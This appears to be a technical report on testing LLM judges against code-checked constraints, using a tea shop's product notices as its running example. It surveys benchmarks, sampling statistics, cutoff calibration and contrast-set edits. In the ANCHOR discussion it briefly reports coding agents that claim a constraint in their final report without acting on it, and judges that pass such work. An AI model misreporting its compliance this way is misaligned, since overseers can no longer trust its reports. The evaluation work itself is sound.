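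For constraints that only people can decide, agreement between annotators approximately limits how well a judge can agree with them. Kruthof wrote the constraints so that a reader could check them from the text, yet on the ones that code could also check, kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.22 to 0.73, with a mean of 0.46. In one set of 55 proposals, one rater found 31 violations and another found 86. A judge that reaches a kappa of 0.46 with such raters agrees with them about as well as another person would. A judge can exceed this limit, because if two people each make independent errors on 5% of cases, they agree 90.5% of the time, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them 95% of the time. If annotators agree poorly, clearer guidance on what counts as a health claim will probably help more than a better judge.

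*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing judges, which the team tried out on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Code handles anything with a checkable answer, and an audit of the judge's raw output looks for missing, impossible or constant scores. In the last stage, which the team has proposed but not yet carried out, experts would grade responses without seeing the judge's scores. The team would keep a judge if its agreement with the experts was not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other.

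Under that rule, the shop is more likely to keep a poor judge if it collects less data, because a small study can detect almost no differences. DeShong and colleagues warn, about an earlier stage of their procedure, that finding no difference is not evidence of equivalence. Under a stricter rule, the shop would set a margin in advance, such as 0.05 in kappa, and keep the judge only if the data rule out a larger shortfall.

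### Choosing what is new

A judge that relies on a shortcut such as length can pass a test on randomly held-out cases, so the shop learns more by making test cases that differ from the training data in a known way.

At a minimum, the test should use prompts that don't appear in training. If responses to the same prompt are split between training and test, the judge may have trained on a response nearly identical to one in the test. New prompts also test whether a single score cutoff works across prompts. If the judge ranks the responses to each new prompt well but a single cutoff separates passing from failing responses badly, its scores probably shift from prompt to prompt.

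A test on new response generators uses notices from models or copywriters that contributed nothing to the training data. It shows whether the judge depends on one writer's habits. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judge quality with Youden's *J*, which is

$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-fail rate}.$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad responses equally often. One judge, Mistral Large, graded two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Its *J* was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B, which is within the margin of error of zero. In mathematics the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be noise. A shop that plans to change its writing model therefore needs labelled notices from the new model.

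Testing on constraints that never appeared in training is useful if the shop expects the judge to enforce whatever a prompt asks for. The shop could leave a whole type of constraint out of the training data, such as a ban on naming competitors, and then test the judge on it. It could also test new versions of familiar constraints. For instance, a minimum length would expose a judge that has learned "shorter is better". If the shop will only enforce A, B and C, it can skip this test.

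In a new combination, the judge has seen each constraint in training, but not together. For example, the training notices might have had a word limit or a ban on health claims, but never both. Vasileva's benchmark builds such combinations by drawing constraints at random and discarding sets whose constraints contradict each other, such as a ban on digits and a requirement for three numbers. This removed about 32% of sets of four and 98% of sets of twelve. The large sets that remain contain more of the constraints that combine easily, so a fair comparison between small and large sets has to use the same mix of constraints in both.

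The shop should report these results separately, next to the result on randomly held-out cases, because an average could hide a complete failure on one generator. Changing one thing at a time helps the shop find the cause of a drop in agreement. If everything will change together in use, the shop should also test that case.

### How many cases

If the judge and *f* agree on all of *n* random, independent cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be above zero. With a rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the data rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. For example, 300 cases without a disagreement put the rate below 1% at the same confidence level.

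However, this limit applies to all cases together and may be a poor guide to how the judge handles violations. If 0.5% of notices break a constraint, a judge that passes everything has a 22% chance of agreeing with *f* on all 300. Only violations count towards the false-pass rate. A random sample of 3,000 notices with a violation rate of 2% contains about 60 violations. Even if the judge catches every one, the shop can only conclude that the false-pass rate is below about 5%. If those 60 are divided equally between A, B and C, the limit for each constraint is about 14%.

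To show that the false-pass rate is below 1%, the shop needs to see no false passes among about 300 violations. At a violation rate of 2%, finding that many takes a random sample of about 15,000 notices. A single false pass among the 300 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

Several responses to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts, because the judge may make the same mistake on all of them. With *m* responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same prompt, the effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the 3,000 notices consist of ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 800.

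### Sampling violations on purpose

The shop can check A on a large pool of notices with almost no effort, then pick 300 that break the word limit and 300 that meet it, instead of waiting for violations to turn up at random. This stratified sampling measures both error rates well. Suppose the judge accepts 15 of the 300 violations, a false-pass rate of 5%, and rejects 6 of the 300 compliant notices, a false-fail rate of 2%.

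Other figures from this sample don't apply to ordinary use until the shop reweights them. In the sample, 6 of the judge's 291 rejections (2%) are wrong. Among 10,000 ordinary notices, 200 would break the limit and 9,800 would meet it. The judge would correctly reject 190 and wrongly reject 196, so about half of its rejections would be wrong. The same judge's kappa would fall from 0.93 in the balanced sample to 0.64 in ordinary use. A kappa therefore means little without the violation rate, and the two error rates are better for comparing judges across samples.

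For C, the shop can't pick out violations in advance, because finding them takes the most work. Instead, it can group notices by the judge's verdict and label a larger share of the rejected ones than of the accepted ones. Suppose the judge accepts 9,600 of 10,000 notices and rejects 400. People label half of the rejected notices and find 100 health claims. They label one in twenty of the accepted notices and find 3 more.

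The judge's estimated false-pass rate for health claims is 23%, with each labelled notice weighted by the number of notices it represents. The 100 health claims labelled in the rejected group represent 200, and the 3 in the accepted group represent 60, so the rate is 60/260. Without weighting, it would be 3/103, or 3%. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on three notices, and anything from about 6% to 47% would be plausible. The shop would learn most by labelling more of the accepted notices, particularly those that score just above the cutoff, and recording how likely it was to select each one.

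### Setting the cutoff on separate data

If the shop uses its test cases to choose a scalar judge's cutoff, it can always reduce one of the two error rates to zero on those cases. For example, a cutoff just above the highest score among 60 violations gives zero false passes on those 60, even if the judge scores at random. On average, 1 in 61 new violations would still score above that cutoff.

The problem gets worse if the shop fits several cutoffs. If it fits a separate cutoff for each of ten kinds of prompt, with six violations per kind, the test still shows no false passes, but on average 1 in 7 new violations would get through. Separate cutoffs may be necessary because scores shift between prompts, but each needs enough data of its own.

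The safe method is to divide the labelled prompts into a calibration set and a test set. The shop uses the calibration set to choose the lowest cutoff that keeps false passes within its limit, then fixes the cutoff and runs the test once. The same method works for a generative judge, though the shop might be choosing between several wordings of the judge's instructions. If the shop makes changes after a bad result, it needs new test cases.

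A cutoff that works for one judge may not suit another. In Kruthof's study, two language models scored the same proposals from 0 to 4 using the same rubric, and GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6. Only a 4 counted as full compliance, and most scores were 3 or 4. For one of the writing models, 7.9% of proposals counted as non-compliant with Opus as the judge and 42.1% with GPT-5.4. The shop therefore has to recalibrate whenever it replaces or retrains its judge.

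### Reporting each constraint

Even if the judge gives only a single score, the shop can use *f* to group the violations by constraint and report the false-pass rate and number of cases for each. The most informative cases are notices that break only one constraint. If a notice breaks both A and C, the judge may reject it for its length, even if it would pass a notice whose only violation was the health claim.

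Suppose a judge instead gives a verdict on each of ten constraints, and each verdict is right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten verdicts are right for only 74% of responses (0.97<sup>10</sup>). A compliant response passes only if all ten are right, so the judge wrongly rejects 26% of compliant responses. A response that breaks one constraint passes only if the judge misses that violation and gets the other nine verdicts right, which happens about 2% of the time. If the shop can tolerate a false-fail rate of at most 10%, each verdict on a compliant response must be right about 99% of the time.

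Real errors may not be independent. Vasileva measured how often the writing models' own failures occurred together and found almost no correlation between most constraints, with an average of 0.07. But the correlation was about 0.5 for constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as two that both involve the number of sentences. A judge that miscounts sentences would probably get both wrong. Its errors would then fall on fewer responses, and more than 74% would have ten correct verdicts. The shop should measure this overall figure directly instead of multiplying the separate ones.

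### Correcting an overall rate

If the shop only wants to know what share of notices comply, for example to choose between two writing models, it can run an imperfect judge on many notices and correct the total. The correction won't show which notices the judge got wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In terms of the two error rates, it is

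$$\text{share that complies} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{false-pass rate}}{1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-fail rate}}.$$

A small labelled sample gives the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge passes 30% of notices that break a constraint and fails 10% of those that comply, and 98% of all notices comply. The judge then accepts 88.8% of notices, so 11.2% appear to break a constraint. The formula corrects the compliance rate to (0.888 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or 98%.

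The correction is only as precise as the estimated error rates. If the shop labels 100 compliant notices and 100 violations, the margin of error in this example is about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a violation rate of 2%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-fail rate, because almost all notices comply. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels. Under that rule, the shop would label about 164 compliant notices and 36 violations, which would reduce the margin to about 7.5 points.

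People could instead label 200 random notices without using the judge, which would give a margin of error of about 2 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is better. If its two error rates are equal, the labelled notices are a random sample and 98% comply, each error rate must be below about 1.8% for the corrected judge to be better. This requirement is easier to meet when about half of the responses comply. Even so, none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between chatbot responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

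Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that often gives narrower margins of error. It takes the judge's acceptance rate on the large set and adds the average difference between the true labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues point out that this estimate is wrong if the labelled sample has a different violation rate from the large set. If half of the labelled notices in the example were violations, the adjustment would be −10 points and the estimate 78.8% instead of 98%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives the right answer if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Reweighting the labelled sample would also correct the estimate.

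A judge's error rates often change when the writer changes. Suppose the shop measures them on notices from its old model, of which 90% comply, and then applies them to a new model, of which 95% comply. Because the new model's style is unfamiliar, the judge wrongly rejects 20% of its compliant notices instead of 10%. The judge accepts 84% of the old model's notices and 77.5% of the new model's. Correcting for the old model's error rates gives compliance estimates of 90% and 79%, so the better model still looks worse, and by a wider margin than before the correction.

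Fiedler shows that dividing by *J* enlarges any such mismatch, so it distorts the comparison most when the judge is weak. In simulations where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using one model's error rates for both gave a worse comparison than no correction at all. In the biology test, the shared correction produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model and reporting the difference before trusting a shared correction. An estimated difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient, because a small labelled sample can easily miss a real difference. The shop can avoid the assumption by labelling a separate sample for each model, but it would then need more labels or have to accept wider margins of error.

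## How closely existing judges agree with constraint labels

A direct test would be to label pairs of responses with a constraint function, train a judge on those pairs, and compare the judge's verdicts with the function's on new responses. No such test seems to have been published, though a paper on another subject may contain one. Li and colleagues label pairs with generated checking functions, but they train the model that writes the responses directly on those pairs, without a judge. The reward model in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* is closer to the shop's plan, but its labels come from people's overall choices, so there is no explicit function to compare it with.

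Most published tests compare existing judges with constraint labels. The dedicated reward models among them were generally trained on broad preferences, which reflect accuracy, tone and helpfulness as well as constraints. The other judges are mostly prompted general language models. A judge trained on labels from *f* might therefore do well even if a general reward model does badly, and a prompted model's success is only weak evidence about judges trained on pairs. The results are more useful for showing how hard constraint labels are to predict and which violations judges tend to miss.

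The newest judges named in these tests are models from early 2026, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pan and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-6.1-sol, but on pairs where the rubric picks no winner. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) compares the verifiers used in training with a stronger "golden" verifier, but cautions that agreement with the golden verifier does not establish that a verdict is correct. The strongest judges of late 2026 may agree with constraint labels more closely than the older ones, but there seem to be no measurements yet.

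### Ranking responses without a checklist

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, which have an average of 5.4 constraints each. All the responses to one instruction come from the same language model, which limits differences in style. Scripts checked the constraints where the source data included such scripts. Otherwise, two annotators judged each response independently, and a third person resolved disagreements. One response ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one (Pareto dominance), which gives 9,145 ordered pairs.

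The benchmark's pairs are probably easier than the ones the shop would face, because annotators removed ambiguous pairs, including those where the losing response was better in style or writing quality. So the benchmark has few comparisons like the one between the dull compliant notice and the charming health claim, where a judge trained on general preferences would probably do worst.

Judges had two tasks. In the first, they ranked the responses without a checklist. In the second, they judged each constraint on a list, and a response's score was the share of constraints it met. Only the general language models did both tasks. Kendall's correlation measures how well the judges ranked the responses. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

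| Judge | Ranking without a checklist | Ranking from checklist verdicts | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | 0.133 | – | – |
| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | 0.072 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.335 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.336 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 | 0.628 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 | 0.660 |
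| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 0.609 | 0.681 |
| People | – | 0.755 | 0.744 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 did best of the eight dedicated reward models, but its correlation of 0.133 means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. Gemini-3-Flash, which compared responses two at a time, ordered about 76% correctly. On instructions with a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer, which take priority over the user's), Skywork's correlation was only 0.039, which is close to guessing.

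The table doesn't show that preference training makes judges worse at matching constraint labels. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did better than Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, two much larger general models from 2024. The general models that clearly beat it are newer and can reason at length before answering. A reward model with a newer base might close much of the gap, even with the same preference data.

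*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same team, reports pair accuracy for a version of the Skywork model. In each pair, one response followed every constraint and the other broke at least one, so *f* would never produce a tie. Skywork's preference matched the label on 57% to 71% of pairs across four test sets. The 71% comes from Multi-IF, where the labels were generated by code, and it may be the closest available measurement of how well a preference-trained scalar judge agrees with a constraint function. Three generative reward models ranged from 46% to 77%. Three of the test sets have at most 150 pairs each, so these figures are rough.

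The instruction-following part of *RewardBench 2* has 160 prompts, also labeled by code. Wen and colleagues ran five judges on several benchmarks and found that *RewardBench 2* was approaching saturation, while the same judges had their lowest average accuracy on IF-RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* uses single-turn prompts and constraints that code can check, and the shop least needs a judge for those constraints. A high score there is therefore poor evidence that a judge can handle C, the ban on health claims.

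Wen and colleagues also checked which benchmark best predicts a judge's usefulness. They had 15 judges pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, and people counted how many constraints the chosen responses met. The judges' results on IF-RewardBench correlated significantly more strongly with this outcome than their results on the older benchmarks did.

Reward systems that score responses against a rubric also misrank some pairs of responses that code can rank correctly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts how often a reward ranks a response that meets fewer code-checkable constraints above one that meets more. Adding code checks to the rubric and overall scores made the reward substantially more reliable on prompts with such constraints.

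### Judging with the checklist in hand

Every general model that did both tasks in the table ranked responses better with the checklist. The improvement was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.054 to 0.238, and smaller for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.513 to 0.572. Weaker judges probably lose much of their accuracy by overlooking constraints in a long instruction. An ordinary scalar judge also has to find the constraints in the prompt by itself. The checklist may not explain the whole improvement, because judges compared pairs without it but assessed single responses with it.

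Even with the checklist, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.609, well below the 0.755 scored by people who had not helped to build the dataset. The judges did best on numerical and format constraints, but they could count in writing, so scalar judges may still struggle to count. They did worst on style and on "situation" constraints, which depend on social context, and these also had the widest gap between judges and people. Constraints that apply in sequence or only under some condition were harder to judge than constraints that all apply together. Responses from stronger models were also harder to judge, so a judge tested on an older model's mistakes may do worse on a newer one's.

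Both models scored lower with reasoning switched off. GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.284 with the checklist and from 0.270 to 0.253 without it. Qwen-3-32B fell from 0.285 to 0.253 with the checklist and from 0.129 to 0.106 without it. A majority vote over five separate judgments raised GLM-4.6's checklist result to 0.484, but voting over more than seven didn't improve it further. A scalar judge has no reasoning step, which may partly explain its disadvantage.

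*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. A small language model wrote the responses, and people labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. They labelled 555 as met, so a judge that always answers "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. Eight of the eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting were less accurate than always answering "yes".

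These accuracies understate how useful the judges were, because the judges did catch some violations. Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, would be about 0.31 for a judge that always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.637. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that were tested both with and without it. Most of the judges labeled partly met constraints as met more often than as partly met.

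Some verdicts also changed even though nothing relevant to the constraint had changed. When the researchers asked the same question five times with random sampling, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave conflicting verdicts on 14.7% of constraints, compared with 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. With random sampling switched off, rewording or rearranging the responses in ways that kept every human label the same changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. For most judges, the changes that affected correctness fixed errors about as often as they introduced them. A stable judge is therefore not necessarily more accurate, but with an unstable one the shop could get a different verdict by submitting the same notice again.

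### Missed violations and false alarms

Judges in IF-RewardBench were much better at recognizing that a response met a constraint than at finding violations. For violations, F1 combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge flagged. Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.909 on constraints that responses followed and 0.681 on violations. Violations made up only about a quarter of the labels, and the same number of mistakes lowers F1 more for the rarer label. People also did worse on violations (0.744) than on followed constraints, so some of the cases are probably debatable. But Qwen-3-32B's F1 of 0.336 on violations is too low for either explanation to fully account for it.

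The *ANCHOR* benchmark (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on constraints such as which files to change, which steps to do first and what to report. Five senior engineers labelled 480 checklist items, using the same evidence as a prompted judge. The judge agreed with the engineers' majority verdict on 89.4% of items, for a kappa of 0.78. The engineers' agreement with each other was slightly higher, at 0.83.

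Kappa was 0.86 on items decided by a fixed rule, 0.79 on straightforward questions of meaning, and 0.69 on items about the order of steps or which of two constraints takes priority. The judge tended to pass items that the agent had only partly fulfilled, which accounted for 41.2% of the disagreements. For instance, a judge might pass an agent that was asked to report the changed files, the commands it ran and the test results but reported only some of these. It might also accept "$2 off when you buy two boxes" as a stated price.

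Another 26.7% of disagreements were about sequence. The judge sometimes accepted work that included both required steps but in the wrong order. In a further 19.4%, the agent acknowledged a constraint in its final report without acting on it, and the judge was more lenient than the engineers. These three patterns account for 87% of the disagreements, and in each the judge leaned towards passing the item. If the judge is equally lenient on notices, an overall kappa of 0.78 would understate the shop's problem, since a false pass harms the shop more than a false fail.

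Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found the opposite pattern. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each write one answer that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. Four prompted judges classified 91.5% to 94.9% of the answers correctly. They caught at least 98.1% of the violations but accepted only 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant answers.

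The violations in SEQUOR were probably easier to spot than those in IF-RewardBench, because a model told to break a constraint is likely to break it plainly, whereas the violations in IF-RewardBench come from models told to comply. SEQUOR also kept only constraints on which three judges mostly agreed, and those three were among the four judges tested. Some of the apparent false fails may be labeling mistakes, since a model asked to avoid all pronouns can easily use one by accident, and the researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand. SEQUOR therefore supports using a judge to catch blatant violations but gives little information about narrow ones.

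### Code and a judge on the same tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used code and a judge to assess the same 120 attempts at desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, against the same criteria. People labelled the attempts separately. The code agreed with people's overall verdict on 113 attempts (94%), and the judge agreed on 95 (79%). On individual criteria, the code agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%.

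Part of this gap arises because the judge and the code used different evidence. The judge read the agent's record of its actions and looked at screenshots, where it is easy to miss that an agent typed two values into one cell instead of two. The code read the contents of the cells. The gap would probably be smaller for the shop, because a judge can read the full text of a 60-word notice. The benchmark also left out 17 tasks whose criteria code couldn't fully check, which favours code.

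The code needed debugging to do this well. The researchers ran 450 simple tasks and had a language model evaluate the outcomes. In 159 of them, the model disagreed with the code on at least one criterion, and in 76 of these the code was wrong. The system repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks with human labels, the code's agreement with people rose from 85.2% to about 94%. This widened its lead over the judge from about 6 percentage points to 15. A team that writes its checks quickly and never audits them may therefore lose less than 15 points of agreement by using a judge instead.

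### Judges that learn from a verdict on each constraint

Trained judges perform best when they are trained on individual constraints. Wen and colleagues built IF-Critic, a 14-billion-parameter generative judge that reads an instruction, a response and a checklist, then writes an explanation and a verdict for each constraint.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote five critiques of each response for IF-Critic's training data. Two other language models checked the critiques for errors, and code counted lengths so that DeepSeek-R1 could correct its verdicts on length constraints. The team then took the majority verdict on each constraint and dropped those with less than 75% agreement. IF-Critic first learned to write critiques like the remaining ones. It then trained on pairs of critiques of the same response that differed only where the rejected critique had given a wrong verdict.

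The team tested IF-Critic on four datasets. People labelled three of them, and code labelled Multi-IF. The F1 scores and label counts in the paper imply roughly these error rates for IF-Critic and for o4-mini, a general reasoning model that was the strongest competitor:

| Test set | IF-Critic: false passes | IF-Critic: false fails | o4-mini: false passes | o4-mini: false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
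| EvalCritic | 23% | 5% | 31% | 6% |
| CFBench | 24% | 5% | 31% | 4% |
| TRACE | 26% | 6% | 40% | 6% |
| Multi-IF | 16% | 5% | 9% | 4% |

IF-Critic missed fewer violations than o4-mini on the three human-labelled sets. It also had a higher average F1 than DeepSeek-R1, which generated its training data (0.866 against 0.815). This is good evidence that a fairly small model can learn to check constraints better than much larger general ones. But IF-Critic still missed about a quarter of the violations on those three sets, far above the 1% that the shop might tolerate. On Multi-IF, where the constraints are simple enough to check with code, o4-mini did better.

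On the same pairs, IF-Critic agreed with the label 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 57% to 71% for Skywork. This comparison somewhat overstates IF-Critic's advantage, because IF-Critic had a checklist, which the Skywork model isn't designed to use, and the team removed the pairs on which IF-Critic gave both responses the same score. Those ties were mistakes, since one response in each pair met every constraint and the other did not.

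At Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025, *AdvancedIF*) fine-tuned a language model on human verdicts to check whether responses met each criterion of a rubric. They chose this over a reward model trained on preference pairs, which they said needs a lot of preference data and produces a reward that is hard to interpret and easy to exploit. In their experiments, the fine-tuned verifier did better than prompted language models. For the public benchmark, however, they used a prompted model, o3-mini, because it was simpler and easier for others to reproduce.

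Both judges take an explicit list of requirements as input when they run, so they are closer to the reader that *f* needs for constraint C than to a judge that replaces *f*. Their success supports training a model to answer "does this notice make a health claim?", which is different from training one to say which of two notices is better.

### Do finer labels explain the gains?

Finer labels explain part of the improvement, according to experiments in IF-Critic that changed or removed one part of the method at a time. Each score averages the F1 on followed constraints and the F1 on violations over the four test sets.

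| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.865 |
| Critiques of one constraint at a time | 0.837 |
| No training on pairs | 0.819 |
| No correction of length verdicts by code | 0.816 |
| Pairs of critiques chosen by overall agreement | 0.805 |
| No filtering of the training critiques | 0.790 |

The most relevant comparison is between two ways of making pairs. Choosing the better and worse critique by overall agreement with the expert verdicts gave a result of 0.805, slightly worse than without any training on pairs. When the two critiques differed only where a verdict was wrong, the result was 0.865. Both methods used the same expert verdicts for each constraint, but the first mixed wrong verdicts with irrelevant differences in wording, which seems to have lowered the result by about 6 points. A shop that labels notices by running *f* could make the same mistake by pairing notices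 that differ in many ways.

IF-Critic still reached 0.819 when trained without preference pairs, compared with 0.668 at best for Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted model from the same family with about five times as many parameters. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on labelled verdicts and explanations, with the pairs adding about 5 points.

Cleaner labels mattered at least as much as finer pairs. Without any filtering, the average fell by 7.5 points, with the largest drop, 11.5 points, on Multi-IF. Removing only the code that counted lengths lowered the average by about 5 points. Some of IF-Critic's advantage over ordinary reward models may therefore come from better labels. A version that assessed one constraint at a time did worse than one that assessed the whole checklist together.

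None of these versions learned from comparisons between responses, so the experiments can't separate the effect of finer labels from the effects of the checklist, the written explanations and the base model. A researcher could isolate the effect of finer labels by running *f* on one set of responses and training two copies of the same base model, one on *f*'s verdict for each constraint and the other on pairs ordered by those verdicts. Scoring both copies against *f* on new responses would also provide the missing direct test of whether a judge trained on preference pairs can replace *f*.

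## Testing with near-misses and searched-for disagreements

Few notices in a random sample are close to the line between passing and failing. Suppose the shop's drafts have between 20 and 100 words, every length is equally common, and the judge accepts anything up to 63 words. It disagrees with *f* about the word limit only on drafts of 61, 62 or 63 words, which are 3 of the 81 possible lengths. The two agree 96% of the time, and the shop can't tell from that figure alone that the judge has the limit in the wrong place.

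Test data also tend to have the same gaps as the training data. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another. In both the training and test sets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence does follow from the other, so a model can gain accuracy just by detecting those words. The paper proposes contrast sets, for which experts make small changes to test cases, usually changing the correct answer. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Writing about 1,000 such cases took roughly a week of one person's work.

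### A near-miss set for the tea notice

To build a near-miss set, the shop takes notices that pass *f* and writes versions that narrowly satisfy or narrowly violate each constraint.

| Constraint | Version | Verdict of *f* |
|---|---|---|
| A: at most 60 words | 59 words | Pass |
| A | 60 words | Pass |
| A | 61 words | Fail |
| B: states the price | "$8 a box" | Pass |
| B | No price | Fail |
| B | "Lovely with our $8 honey", with no price for the tea | Fail |
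| C: no health claim | "It settles the stomach" | Fail |
| C | "Your stomach will thank you" | Fail |
| C | "No miracle cures, just good tea" | Pass |

Testing all three lengths is more informative than testing a single overlong notice. If a judge's score falls smoothly with length, it drops by about the same small amount from 59 to 60 words as from 60 to 61. If the judge has learned the limit, its score should drop much more from 60 to 61. The shop can then repeat the comparison under a prompt that allows 80 words, where going from 60 to 61 shouldn't matter. It has to compare the sizes of the drops within each prompt, because a scalar judge's scores can shift from one prompt to another.

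The honey version catches a judge that looks only for a dollar sign. The last three rows catch a judge that relies on a list of medical words. For C, it's better to replace a phrase than to add one, since adding text also makes the notice longer. Changing "teapot" to "stomach" in "Your teapot will thank you" creates a health claim without changing the word count.

### Two families of edits

A verdict-changing edit, such as changing "teapot" to "stomach", changes whether the notice meets a constraint and as little else as possible. A verdict-preserving edit, such as changing "$8" to "eight dollars", alters the notice's style, length or wording but not whether it meets any constraint.

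If the judge accepts a notice both before and after an edit that breaks a constraint, it is insensitive to that constraint, at least in that wording. If an edit that shouldn't affect the verdict changes the judge's verdict, the judge relies on something other than the constraint. The shop should record the change in score as well as the verdict, because a tiny change in score can flip the verdict on a notice that was already close to the cutoff.

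In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced both kinds of test for language models under the name CheckList, adapting them from a software-testing method that checks how a program's output changes when its input changes. An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes an edit that should change the answer only in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a customer's complaint shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive. Neither test requires knowing the correct answer for the original text.

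CheckList also includes sets of simple cases that each target one skill, and these revealed large differences between models that scored similarly on a standard test. Two models that classified text as positive or negative, based on BERT and RoBERTa, were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on the standard test. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the BERT model failed 84.8% of the time and the RoBERTa model 7.2%. Three commercial services failed at least 90% of these cases. Current language models presumably handle simple negation much better than these systems from 2019 and 2020, but the shop's judge faces a similar problem when a notice denies a health claim.

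The shop needs both kinds of edits because either kind alone can miss a bad judge. A judge that accepts everything never changes its verdict after a verdict-preserving edit, and a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit gets every verdict-changing one right. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which counts a group of related cases as correct only if the model gets every one right. A judge that accepts everything would be right on four of the nine versions in the table, but its consistency would be zero.

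As with the weighted sum, a judge that lowers the score for a health claim can still rank a lively notice containing the claim above a plain compliant one. To rank reliably, it must deduct more for the mildest violation than it adds for the most appealing change of style.

### Certifying an edit

An edit is useful only if the shop knows whether it changed the verdict. For constraints that code can check, the shop can find out by running an audited *f* before and after the edit. It should compare the results for each constraint, because an edit can change more than its author intended. For example, adding "It settles the stomach" to a 58-word notice brings it to 62 words, so the edit breaks both A and C, and a judge that rejects the edited notice may be responding only to its length. A verdict-changing edit belongs in the set only if exactly one constraint's result changes, and a verdict-preserving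 edit only if none does.

Gardner and colleagues advise against automatically generating edits that change the verdict, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. The shop already has a procedure that can check A, so it can produce thousands of notices of 60 and 61 words. For C, it needs at least two people to label every version independently. They shouldn't see the two versions side by side, or they could guess that one is supposed to fail. If they disagree about a version, such as one that promises "a soothing cup", it should go into a separate set until the shop has clarified its guidance.

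Neither the person who wrote an edit nor the judge under test should certify it. Gardner and colleagues also recommend writing contrast sets without consulting a model's answers. If the shop keeps only edits that its current judge gets wrong, the set will reflect that judge's weaknesses and make a competing judge look better than it is.

### Cancelling the traces of rewriting

Language models can write edits easily, but they often change more than they were asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, nearly always corrected typos while rewriting text for another purpose. If the shop's notices contain typos and a model rewrites them to add a health claim, the corrected spelling could raise the score and make the judge appear to favour health claims.

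RATE cancels such traces by rewriting twice. Starting from a notice *y* without a health claim, the model writes a version *y*′ with one, then rewrites *y*′ to remove the claim again, giving *y*″. The comparison leaves out the original:

$$\text{effect of the claim} = \text{average of } \big[r(x,y') - r(x,y'')\big]$$

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. For notices that start with a claim, the procedure runs in reverse.

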